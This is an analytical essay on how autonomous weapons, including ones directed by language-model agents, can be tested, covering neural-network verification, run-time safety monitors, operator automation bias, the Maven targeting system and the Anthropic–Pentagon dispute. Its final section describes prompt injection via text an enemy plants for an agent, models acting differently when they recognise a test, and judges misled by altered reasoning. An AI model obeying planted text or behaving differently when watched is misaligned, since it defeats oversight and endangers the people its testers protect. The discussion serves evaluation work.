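All these methods assume that the trials are a fair sample of the situations in which the weapon will operate, or that testers know how to correct for the difference. If the Tern flies 59 clean trials, all in dry weather, it could still fail every time it rains. The 5 per cent bound would apply only to dry weather, and if 30 per cent of missions are in rain, the overall failure rate could be more than 30 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini write that the reliability of software always means its reliability in a particular environment, and that they knew of no way to calculate its reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

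The driverless-car record illustrates the same problem. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, cites a study of one company's cars in San Francisco. The early test areas had a lower crash rate than the county average, but after the commercial launch the cars drove in places where the expected rate was more than 30 per cent above that average. Waymo now adjusts its human benchmark for where its cars drive, but no adjustment can make up for conditions that are missing from the record. Its comparison covers surface streets in cities with little snow, and Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. The 271 million miles therefore help very little in predicting how a Waymo would handle a mountain road in a blizzard.

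Weapon testers often deliberately make trials harder than expected use, because they learn more from difficult flights. Suppose the sun is low in half of the Tern's trials but in only a tenth of its expected missions, and the Tern fails in 4 per cent of low-sun flights and in no others. The failure rate would be 2 per cent in the trials, but the expected rate in use would be 0.4 per cent. To estimate the rate in use, testers need to know how often the Tern will fly when the sun is low, and an enemy who learns of the weakness could make such flights more common by moving its radars at dawn.

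## Can mathematical proof or run-time limits cover what trials miss?

Trials only sample the conditions a weapon is designed to operate in, so it may still fail in conditions that testers didn't try. *Formal verification* can close some of these gaps by proving mathematically that a model of the system has a stated property for every input in a defined set. *Run-time assurance* adds a separate monitor that can take control before bad commands from the main software do harm.

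One form of verification, *model checking*, suits software with a limited number of states. Engineers describe the software's states and the moves between them, and a program explores every possible sequence. Suppose the engineers of the Tern, the invented radar-hunting munition, require that it never come down away from a target with its warhead armed. The checker would try an abort at every moment of the flight, so it would catch the late abort that leaves the warhead armed even if no analyst had thought of it, but only if someone had written down the requirement.

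### Proving something about a neural network

The best-studied neural-network case is ACAS Xu, a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its rules filled a table of more than two gigabytes, so researchers trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in under three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance, direction and heading of the other aircraft, and the speeds of both. It scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could still miss bad advice in a situation that fell between two simulated ones.

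In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried to prove ten properties of these networks. One property is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead, 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and closing fast. Their program searches for an input meeting these conditions that produces that output. If it shows that none exists, it has proved the property.

It can do this because each neuron's arithmetic is simple. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total, or zero if the total is negative. Take a toy network with two inputs, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and 1, and two neurons:

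first = max(0, 2*a* − *b*)

second = max(0, *b* − *a*)

The output is their sum, and the engineers want to prove that it never exceeds 2.5.

1. They bound each neuron separately. The first cannot exceed 2 and the second cannot exceed 1, so the output cannot exceed 3. This is too loose to settle the question.
2. They split the problem and first suppose that *b* is no greater than *a*. The second neuron then gives 0, so the output cannot exceed 2.
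3. They then suppose that *b* is greater than *a*. In that case 2*a* − *b* is less than *a*, so neither neuron can exceed 1, and the output again cannot exceed 2.

The two cases cover every input, so the property is proved without running the network. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, and splitting on all of them would produce 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number. Verifiers therefore split only where the bounds are too loose.

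Katz and colleagues' program took about eight hours to prove the head-on property for all 42 networks to which it applied. Proving another property for 41 networks took more than four and a half days, and the program ran out of time on four more. A third property was false, and the program found an encounter in which the network disagreed with the original table. A fourth property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers later decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable, so the mistake was in the property.

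All these proofs concern the advice. Proving that aircraft following it will not collide would also require a model of how the aircraft move.

### What verifiers could handle in 2025

Verifiers have become much faster. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, with a time limit of under two minutes per check. The table gives results for the winning tool.

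| Network | Size (parameters) | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 each | Suitable advice in a defined set of encounters | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Large image classifier | 138 million | Same label after small changes to between one pixel and all 150,528 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | About 70,000 | Same label after a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel | 125 | 0 | 75 |
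| Indoor object recognition | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Same label after a tiny camera movement, such as a hundredth of a millimetre | 94 | 5 | 1 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small changes to the pixels | 0 | 43 | 2 |

A network's size alone does not determine whether a proof is possible. The tool settled every check on the largest network but struggled with much smaller transformers, partly because its developers, who supplied the transformer benchmark, had left out the easy cases. The traffic-sign networks had correctly identified the signs in 82 to 96 per cent of ordinary German photographs, yet in 43 of 45 checks the tool found a small change to an image that fooled them. A failed proof can therefore still help testers by giving them a specific image to study.

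Verifiers have bugs too. For one benchmark, researchers built 50 false properties, each with a hidden counterexample. One tool reported proving 12 of them and another 18. Kaulen and colleagues also found counterexamples that broke a property on one computer but not on another, because the two machines rounded numbers differently. A proof about the Tern's classifier would have to allow for the rounding on the Tern's processor. It would also help if verifiers produced proofs that a separate program could check, which the competition's organisers want to require eventually.

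### Which properties can engineers specify?

The rule "Never release a weapon outside this area" is easy to specify. The area is a set of coordinates, and the software must not issue a release command when its measured position is outside them. Engineers can prove that the software obeys this rule for every position and every classifier output. But the proof assumes that the measured position is right. If an enemy feeds the Tern false satellite signals, it can attack outside the area while its software still obeys the rule about measured position.

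The rule "never strike a civilian" has no such definition. The Tern's camera outputs an array of numbers, so a proof would need a precise description of every array that shows a civilian, at any distance, in any light and partly hidden by any tree. Nobody knows how to write that description, which is largely why engineers train a classifier instead. Even a perfect description of how civilians look would not be enough, because a person's legal status can depend on things a camera cannot record.

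The image properties in the table are substitutes for what a weapon needs. Engineers might prove that no tiny change to the pixels in one photograph of a cement mixer makes the classifier label it a radar, but that proof would not cover the same mixer seen from the other side. The camera-movement proofs are closer to what a weapon needs, but they cover only a hundredth of a millimetre of movement, and the Tern travels 60 metres in a second.

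Another approach is to define the set of images as those that a second network can generate. In one of the competition's benchmarks, this second network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a chosen distance, and the verifier checks whether the network being tested estimates that distance correctly. The proof then covers every scene that the generator can draw within the chosen settings, but trials are still needed to check whether those scenes resemble real roads.

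For some weapons, engineers can specify a substitute for the rule they want. The Tern could carry a radio receiver and dive only if it had detected military radar pulses from within 50 metres of its aim point in the last ten seconds. Engineers could prove that the software follows this rule. The rule doesn't refer to civilians, but it would exclude nearly all cement mixers as targets. It would also prevent attacks on any enemy radar that switched off in time, and an enemy could defeat it by putting a transmitter on a civilian truck. Trials would have to measure how well the substitute works.

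The Department of Defense recommends using formal verification alongside test results in an assurance case. It warns that the method may not suit behaviour involving complex interactions with the physical world, which includes most of what a weapon does.

### How run-time assurance works

Run-time assurance reduces the amount that engineers have to prove. Instead of proving that a neural network never gives a dangerous command, they build a simpler system around it:

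1. A monitor measures the weapon's position, speed and heading many times a second.
2. A switching rule calculates whether the weapon could still stay within its limits if the backup took over now.
3. When the answer is about to become no, a trusted backup takes control and carries out a simple manoeuvre, such as a level turn.

F-16s already have a system of this kind. It predicts when the jet is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

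The backup has to take over before the weapon reaches the limit. Suppose the Tern flies straight at the edge of its box at speed *v*, and its backup is a turn at bank angle *φ*. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give the radius of such a turn as *v*² ÷ (*g* tan *φ*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the monitor and controls take *t* seconds to respond and the position may be wrong by *e* metres, then

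margin = *vt* + *v*² ÷ (*g* tan *φ*) + *e*

At 60 metres per second, with a 45-degree bank, a delay of 2.5 seconds and a position error of 30 metres, this comes to

150 + 367 + 30 = 547 metres

Doubling the speed would raise the margin to about 1,800 metres, because the turn radius grows with the square of the speed. A tailwind of 15 metres per second would raise the margin at the original speed to about 740 metres, because it would carry the Tern towards the boundary throughout the delay and the turn.

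The simplest rule would keep the Tern 547 metres from every edge, but this would put about a fifth of a ten-kilometre box off limits. A better monitor predicts the backup turn from the Tern's current position and heading, so it can let the Tern fly close alongside a boundary but not straight at it.

### A flight test with a hostile pilot

Singletary and colleagues tested such a monitor, called Guardrails, on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that AI agents had flown in mock dogfights. In September 2024 they completed 14 test points over five flights. A human pilot flew the jet and deliberately tried to break limits on its position, altitude and g-force.

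Guardrails blends the pilot's commands with the backup's instead of switching abruptly:

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command

Far from any limit, *λ* is close to 0 and the pilot has control. It rises to 1 at the limit.

In one test, the pilot flew straight at an invisible boundary. Guardrails banked the jet until it was flying parallel to the boundary and held it there for about 25 seconds while the pilot tried to roll across. In another, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits for ten minutes. The jet stayed within its position and altitude limits throughout.

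The g-force limits did not hold exactly. Guardrails never requested more than 4 g, but the real controls overshot its requests by fractions of a g, and its simplified model of the aircraft assumed they would not. The mathematical guarantee applied to that model, which also treated the jet as a single point in still air. Only flying could show how much these simplifications mattered. The team suggests using a more detailed model or a larger safety margin.

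The flights are good evidence that the method can work on a real fighter. But 14 successes, if independent, would rule out only failure rates above about 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The adversary was also human, and may not try the same combinations of commands as a faulty neural network. Singletary runs a company that develops safeguards of this kind, so an independent test would be useful.

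### Failures that the safeguard adds

A monitor that relies on the same sensor as the main software can make the same mistakes. If false satellite signals shift the Tern's apparent position by two kilometres, both the autopilot and the monitor will place it inside the box even when it has left. Similarly, in 2003 the Patriot's computer mistook the Tornado for a missile partly because it received no IFF reply, and the battery's attempt to check the jet's identity depended on the same IFF.

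A separate sensor such as an inertial unit helps because it tracks position from the weapon's own movements and does not need satellite signals. However, its errors grow during the flight, so the weapon needs a larger margin. If the error could reach 500 metres by the end, the Tern's margin in still air would have to exceed a kilometre. Testers should feed false positions to the whole weapon, because a test of the monitor alone would not reveal the shared weakness.

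Needless aborts are another risk. A monitor that checks the Tern ten times a second makes 24,000 checks in forty minutes. If each has a one in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99999²⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.21

About a fifth of flights would end for no reason. Requiring three alarms in a row would almost eliminate this problem, but it would delay a needed intervention by 0.2 seconds, or 12 metres of flight. Guardrails also tended to be cautious. One began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, and the jet bobbed up and down there while the pilot pushed against the limit.

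The hardest problem is a weapon that has no safe fallback left. Suppose the Tern dives at 60 degrees, takes half a second to react and pulls out along a curve with a radius of 180 metres. It then needs about 116 metres of height to abort, so it cannot avoid the ground in the last 2.2 seconds of its dive. A car travelling at 54 kilometres an hour covers about 33 metres in that time. To keep vehicles at least 50 metres from the impact, the monitor would have to abort if any vehicle were within 83 metres of the target when the Tern could last pull out. After that, the Tern might still be able to disarm its warhead, but it would crash.

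Some weapons have no clear safe fallback. An air-defence battery that holds its fire protects friendly aircraft, but it may let a missile through to the base. A drone boat that stops becomes an obstacle, as one did off California in July 2025.

Test teams often have a fallback that the fielded weapon will lack. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) analyses a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network flies an aircraft as a wingman. Besides run-time assurance, the aircraft carries a safety pilot who can take over at any time. If the pilot steps in during such a test, testers should count it as a failure of the run-time assurance, even if the aircraft lands undamaged.

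### What becomes easier to test

The monitor makes limits on area, altitude, speed and flight time much easier to test. Testers can replace the Tern's main software with a program that constantly tries to exceed them, much as the pilot did in the X-62A, and check whether the monitor and backup keep the aircraft within them. The results should still apply after engineers retrain the classifier, as long as the monitor, the backup and the aircraft's handling stay the same. Without the monitor, each new version might need its own long series of flights to show that the aircraft stays within its limits.

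The Department of Defense notes that run-time assurance also lets testers explore a system's behaviour more aggressively, because the backup can recover the vehicle when something goes wrong. The department warns, however, that the safety boundary is hard to define when it depends on many variables. The monitor and backup also need to be verified.

A boundary does not improve target recognition inside it. If the classifier mistakes one truck in a thousand for a radar, the Tern can hit a truck well inside its boundary while obeying every limit. It will also miss as many netted radars as it would without the boundary. Testers still need images, decoys and live trials to check for both kinds of error.

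A boundary can still reduce the danger to civilians by keeping the Tern away from busy roads, so that it passes fewer vehicles. Planners could use a map and a traffic survey to estimate how many vehicles it would pass. But the enemy decides where to put its radars, and may well put them beside a busy road.

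## Do tests of the weapon show how its operators will behave?

In a supervised weapon, a person is supposed to catch the software's targeting mistakes. The fault tree for the later Tern, which sends video to an operator, assumed that the operator would miss one mistake in ten. Testing the Tern alone cannot measure that rate, because it depends on what operators see, how much time they have and how much they trust the machine. In 2003, Patriot crews trusted a computer that the Army's tests had shown to misclassify aircraft.

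### Too much trust and too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. It leads to errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. An operator who trusts the Tern too much lets it dive on trucks. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement. It leads an operator to call off good attacks, which wastes most of the Tern's value.

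Testers need to count both how often operators accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, because an operator who stops every attack would catch every mistake while rejecting all the right advice. Testers can also time how long operators take to intervene, and estimate their workload by asking them or by seeing how slowly they answer a radio call. To find out whether operators understand the weapon, testers can pause a simulation, blank the screens and ask what the weapon will do next. Asking this before the Hornet shootdown might have revealed that an officer did not expect a "ready" launcher to fire at once. The Department of Defense describes its measures for teams of humans and autonomous systems as "not yet comprehensive or mature".

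Making a weapon more accurate can make its operator worse at catching its mistakes. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose the Tern misidentifies one truck in 100 and its operator catches half of the mistakes, so it hits one truck in 200. Engineers then cut the error rate to one in 500. If the operator still caught half, the Tern would hit one truck in 1,000. But an operator who hardly ever sees a mistake might catch only one in 20, and the Tern would then hit about one truck in 526. It would still be safer than before, but by much less than a test of the classifier would suggest.

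### Experiments with civilians and cadets

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more with seven or ten seconds for each. In most of those ten, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

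With AI advice, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge of AI seems to increase people's trust in it, while extensive knowledge seems to make them more careful. But the evidence on experts is limited, because only 25 participants answered both of the study's quiz questions about AI correctly. The advice was often right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of five when practising the task, and guessing would give 2.5, so many had little reason to prefer their own judgement.

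Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier study. When the AI's advice was wrong on the easier rounds, the cadets switched to it about 8 per cent of the time and the civilians about 18 per cent. The figures are adjusted for practice scores because the cadets were much better at the task.

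The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source of the advice as extensively tested. Relying more on a tested source is sensible if the tests covered the current conditions. But a crew that hears the Tern has passed its trials may trust it just as much over snow, where nobody has tried it.

Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of trials in both groups, far more often than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. It is based on 516 cadet trials, about as many as the design would produce if every easier round with AI advice were included. If so, many of the people counted as rejecting correct advice had agreed with it from the start and had no reason to change their answer.

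The cadets' results are encouraging, but the cadets were volunteers on an introductory course, and a tired crew in its tenth hour on duty may behave differently. The experiment also measured only errors of commission. The operator of a supervised weapon is at least as likely to make an error of omission, because the weapon attacks unless the operator notices something wrong.

### The USS Vincennes

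In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar tracks and other data for the crew. Kahn and colleagues treat the shootdown as an example of the harm that algorithm aversion can do. By their account, Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own wrong judgement.

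It may be more accurate to say that the crew misread largely correct data. Crews who distrust a reliable system need evidence of its accuracy, while crews who misread it because they already expect an attack may need a clearer display or more practice under stress. To tell these problems apart in a trial, testers have to record what the crew believed the screen showed as well as what the crew did. A test that checked only whether Aegis tracked the airliner correctly would not have revealed the danger.

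### Planting mistakes

In an operational test, testers can measure how well operators supervise the weapon by planting mistakes for them to catch. For the Tern, testers could run a simulated mission in which the classifier labels a civilian truck as a radar, and see whether the operator calls off the attack.

The planted mistakes have to be rare. If one attack in ten is a planted mistake, operators will soon start looking for them, which they might not do in a war where the Tern has made no mistakes all week. Rare mistakes produce little data, so one solution is to test many crews and plant a single mistake in each crew's otherwise ordinary four-hour shift. If 12 of 60 crews miss it, the estimated miss rate is 20 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 11 to 32 per cent).

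Testers can measure the effect of fatigue by planting the mistake in the first hour for half of the crews and in the last hour of a night shift for the rest. If four of 30 crews miss it early and eight of 30 miss it late, fatigue may be the reason, but a difference that size could easily be luck. Testers would need several times as many crews to be reasonably sure.

Tests should use typical crews. The developer's experts know which scenes confuse the classifier and will look twice at a cement mixer at sunset, but a newly trained gunner may not. Tests should also run at a realistic pace, with several Terns in the air, radio calls coming in and a commander asking why the crew hasn't hit anything yet.

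The crews also need to work under the orders they would have in war. Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures can require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Operators who follow such orders will approve the machine's mistakes even if they have no automation bias, and a laboratory test of individual operators would not reveal this problem.

### A veto that comes too late

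Even an attentive operator cannot stop an attack if the abort command arrives too late for the weapon to respond. Suppose the Tern dives from a height of 400 metres at 60 metres per second and an angle of 60 degrees. It hits the ground after 7.7 seconds and, as calculated earlier, cannot pull out during the last 2.2. The radio link delays signals by half a second each way.

| Seconds into the dive | Event |
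|---|---|
| 0.0 | The Tern starts to dive on a truck |
| 0.5 | The video reaches the operator, who is watching another Tern |
| 2.5 | The operator looks at the right screen |
| 4.5 | The operator recognises a truck |
| 5.3 | The operator presses the abort button |
| 5.5 | The Tern can no longer pull out |
| 5.8 | The abort command arrives |
| 7.7 | The Tern hits the truck |

The operator noticed the mistake and made the right decision, but the veto came 0.3 seconds too late. An expert watching only one Tern would not have spent two seconds looking elsewhere, and would have saved the truck. A demonstration with that expert would therefore make it seem that the veto works.

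Average response times can also mislead. The operator has 4.5 seconds to press the button after seeing the dive. If operators' response times follow a bell curve with an average of four seconds and a standard deviation of one second, about 31 per cent of their aborts will come too late.

Starting the dive from 600 metres would give the operator almost four more seconds, but it would also give the enemy more time to shoot the Tern down. Alternatively, the Tern could wait for approval before each dive, which would make it semi-autonomous. A slow operator would then lose a target instead of letting the Tern hit a truck, but an enemy could prevent every attack by jamming the radio.

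### Checking AI-generated targets in the Iran war

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, raised similar doubts about human checks on a targeting aid. The Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify high-priority targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Anthropic's language model Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets, according to The New York Times (2026). Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select targets on its own and that human commanders decide on strikes. Maven is therefore not an autonomous weapon, and neither is a cruise missile that flies to a building people chose.

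*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Maven helped to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war. If a careful check takes half an hour, checking them all in a day would take 21 people working round the clock. Before the war, an American corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. But staff may have checked many of the Iranian targets years earlier, so the daily total does not show how much attention each one received. Former officials said that the software had largely worked as programmed, but that the people using it might be unable to keep up (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

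On the first day, at least one American missile struck a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported 182, including 168 children. American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, but by late September the military had not officially accepted responsibility. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, according to KEYT, and a US official said the failures went back years. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October.

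Sources disagree about AI's part in the strike. In Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts. They said that the compound was probably on a target list that the United States had compiled over decades, and that AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's review had named overreliance on AI as one cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staffing cuts, according to Erfan's summary in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026). The headline of Erfan's article overstates AI's role. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted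 Minab Strike* (2026).

These accounts are partly compatible. Maven could have recommended the building because people had recorded it as a military site, and a person could then have approved it. Nothing published shows what the reviewers saw or how long they looked, so outsiders can't tell whether a recommendation from Maven made them less careful (automation bias).

Slower work might not have saved the school. Albergotti reports that people normally review such targets in the last day or two before a strike, and can have software compare old and new satellite images if something looks wrong. It is unclear whether anyone did. Reviewers who had only the outdated record would have had little reason to doubt it, however alert they were. A human check adds little protection when the person and the machine rely on the same wrong information.

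Testers could look for this weakness by adding schools and clinics to a mock target list, with outdated records that describe them as barracks, and counting how many the reviewers pass on to the commander. If half of the reviewers also received current images, the difference between the groups would show how much of the problem came from the records.

Central Command, the Maven office and Palantir, which makes the software, have since made dozens of changes, according to *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), The Yeshiva World's summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now flag inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, although it still cannot correct the military's main databases. The flags should catch some errors, but reviewers may come to treat the absence of a flag as proof that a target is sound, which would be an error of omission. Testers could check for this by switching off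 the flag for some of the planted schools. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing autonomous systems does not cover such trials, because it excludes decision aids that do not physically act.

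## Can weapons directed by large language models be tested well enough?

A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to respond to written instructions, and it can also operate other software. Anthropic's Claude, for example, was used alongside Maven in the Iran war. Two days before that war began, Anthropic publicly refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", referring to the most capable models, including Anthropic's own.

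### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Amodei did not object to autonomous weapons in principle and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make the models more reliable, but that the department had not accepted. The company also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans.

The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Its main argument was about who should decide how the military uses the model, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that its concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. Under Secretary Emil Michael later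 testified that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time for any exception, which would be unworkable in combat. But the judge found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any role in operations beyond its usage rules. Those rules were only contractual, and the company could neither see what the military did with Claude nor stop it.

The Pentagon's argument does not address Amodei's claim about reliability, which tests could help to settle. Anthropic's judgement deserves some weight because the company has studied how its models fail and risked a contract worth up to $200 million by refusing. But Amodei's statement contains no failure rate, so outsiders can't tell how far short Claude falls or what test result would change Anthropic's mind. Other suppliers' silence is not evidence that their models are better. In court, the government conceded that Claude posed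 no more risk to national security than any other "black box" model.

After the refusal, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth had the company labelled a supply-chain risk under two separate legal designations. The court in San Francisco ruled one of them unlawful on 27 August, partly because it punished the company for its public criticism. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). That ruling supports restrictions on the use of Claude by the military, and by contractors in their Pentagon work. Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October. The petition was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s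 Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Neither ruling settled whether a language model is reliable enough to run a weapon.

There was no public evidence in April 2026 that the Pentagon used any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes.

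Some weapons companies are building related models to direct weapons. Fury, from the American company Scout AI, turns a general order into coordinated actions by a ground vehicle and several drones. It uses a model that takes in video and a written instruction and outputs commands for the vehicle. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* reports that Fury has run on real hardware without a script or manual intervention. TechSpot reports that, after a demonstration with lethal systems, Scout AI estimated that deployment was at least another year of development away.

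A person might order a weapon directed by a large language model to destroy the blue truck 500 metres east of an airfield. This arguably makes the weapon semi-autonomous, because a person has picked a particular truck. But the software has to work out which truck the order describes, and if two blue trucks are parked there, it in effect selects the target.

### What makes these models harder to test

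Suppose engineers replace the classifier in the Tern, the invented radar-hunting munition, with a language model. The model reads a written order, watches the video and uses software tools to check a map, steer and dive. The old classifier took in a picture and gave a score, so testers knew what kind of input to vary. A commander might order the new Tern to hit the radar by the bridge unless people are nearby, and nobody can list every order a commander might write.

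An agent, meaning a model with tools and perhaps a memory, also gathers some of its own information. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that testers therefore can't fix all its inputs beforehand. Text that an agent finds can also act as an instruction. An enemy might broadcast a message saying that the battery commander has cancelled the attack, or paint "field hospital" on the roof of a radar truck. An older classifier would treat the paint only as a pattern, but an agent could read the words, so testers would need a red team to write deceptive text as well as one to hang camouflage nets.

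Tests should also vary the wording of orders. "Hit the radar by the bridge" and "engage the emitter next to the crossing" mean much the same to a gunner, but testers can't assume that the model will respond to both in the same way. They could write each order in several ways and see how often the chosen target changes.

Even with identical wording, the answer can vary. Richard and colleagues cite research in which models gave different answers to the same prompt under settings that users expected to remove all randomness. Suppose the new Tern dives on a certain parked truck in one run out of 50. A single trial with that truck will probably look fine. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the mistake at least once, testers need

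ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.98) ≈ 149 runs

of the same scene. The 32 flights that covered every pair of conditions for the old Tern would become 4,768.

Mistakes can also build up over a mission. If the Tern takes 20 steps and gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it gets all 20 right in about 82 per cent of missions, provided that the errors are independent. Usually they won't be, because each step uses the results of the one before. If the Tern misreads the map at step three, it may carry out the remaining 17 steps sensibly but for the wrong bridge. Testers who look only at the outcome will also miss the runs in which the Tern reached the right target by luck.

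A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Its training text includes descriptions of exercises and war games, so an invented country or an unusually tidy scenario could reveal that it is being tested. Testers can run the same scenario twice, once with obvious signs of an exercise and once with realistic maps and radio traffic. If the model attacks doubtful targets in 2 per cent of the obvious tests and 8 per cent of the realistic ones, the 2 per cent figure is a poor guide to its behaviour in combat. If the rates match, either the model ignores such clues or it recognised both scenarios as tests.

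An agent can change after its tests. Michael's case for the designation included a fear that Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced". According to undisputed evidence in the San Francisco case, a deployed Claude model can't change by itself. But Richard and colleagues show that an agent with a memory can behave differently a month later even if its model hasn't changed. This matters less for a Tern that starts each flight with an empty memory than for a command system that plans Tern attacks for weeks.

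The Pentagon tests each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. According to the San Francisco court, evaluators give the model prompts that imitate real applications, then compare its answers with baselines and with people's responses. This is a reasonable way to test an analyst's assistant, but testing the new Tern this way would leave out the sensors, the tools and most of the steps.

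### A method for testing agents

Richard and colleagues studied agents that help commanders track forces and plan, rather than agents that control weapons, but many of the difficulties are the same. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen experts. Agents weaken all eight assumptions behind these practices, including that repeated trials sample one stable process and that tests of a part reliably show how it will behave inside a larger system.

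Their remedy is to build an assurance case from ten narrower claims instead of trying to prove that a whole system is safe. The first six claims concern a single agent, and the last four concern several agents working together.

| Claim | What testers would examine | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent works within a stated mission | Results across a sample of the situations that the mission allows | An enemy keeps changing the situations |
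| It takes acceptable steps | The choice, order and settings of the tools it uses | Labelling every step is slow and costly |
| It obeys fixed limits | Whether a checker blocks forbidden actions before they happen | Goals in plain language are hard to turn into exact rules |
| Testers can detect a change in behaviour | The spread between repeated runs, then any departure from it in service | A good average can hide severe instability |
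| They can find the cause | Replays of recorded runs, and runs with altered memories | Systems rarely record where each memory came from |
| Corrections take effect | Whether a correction reaches everything that relied on the error, and how fast | Damage can build up first |
| The team performs as tests of its members predict | The gap between predicted and actual results | Normal variation can be larger than the effect |
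| Testers can observe how agents pass on work | What later agents do after testers distort a message | The messages have no fixed format |
| Testers can trace errors | How far a planted error spreads | A false message can look perfectly valid |
| Testers can detect new group behaviour | Actions that arise only when the agents work together | Nobody has validated the warning thresholds |

To detect a change in the new Tern, testers would keep the model version, tools and starting memory the same, run one mission many times and log every step. They might find that in 97 to 99 per cent of runs it checks the map before diving. If that rate fell to 80 per cent in service, something would have changed, even if no Tern had yet hit a truck.

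Richard and colleagues based their proposal on a review of other people's methods and did no tests of their own. Much of their evidence comes from civilian research. In one experiment they cite, an attacker got unsafe output less than 3 per cent of the time from either of two models alone, but 43 per cent of the time by combining them. That is a good reason to test the whole team of agents, although a deliberate attack differs from a command system going wrong.

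The review also describes a weakness of automated judges, which are language models that grade an agent's record. Changing the agent's written reasoning but not its actions could raise a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. Richard and colleagues would use such judges to explore failures rather than to certify a system.

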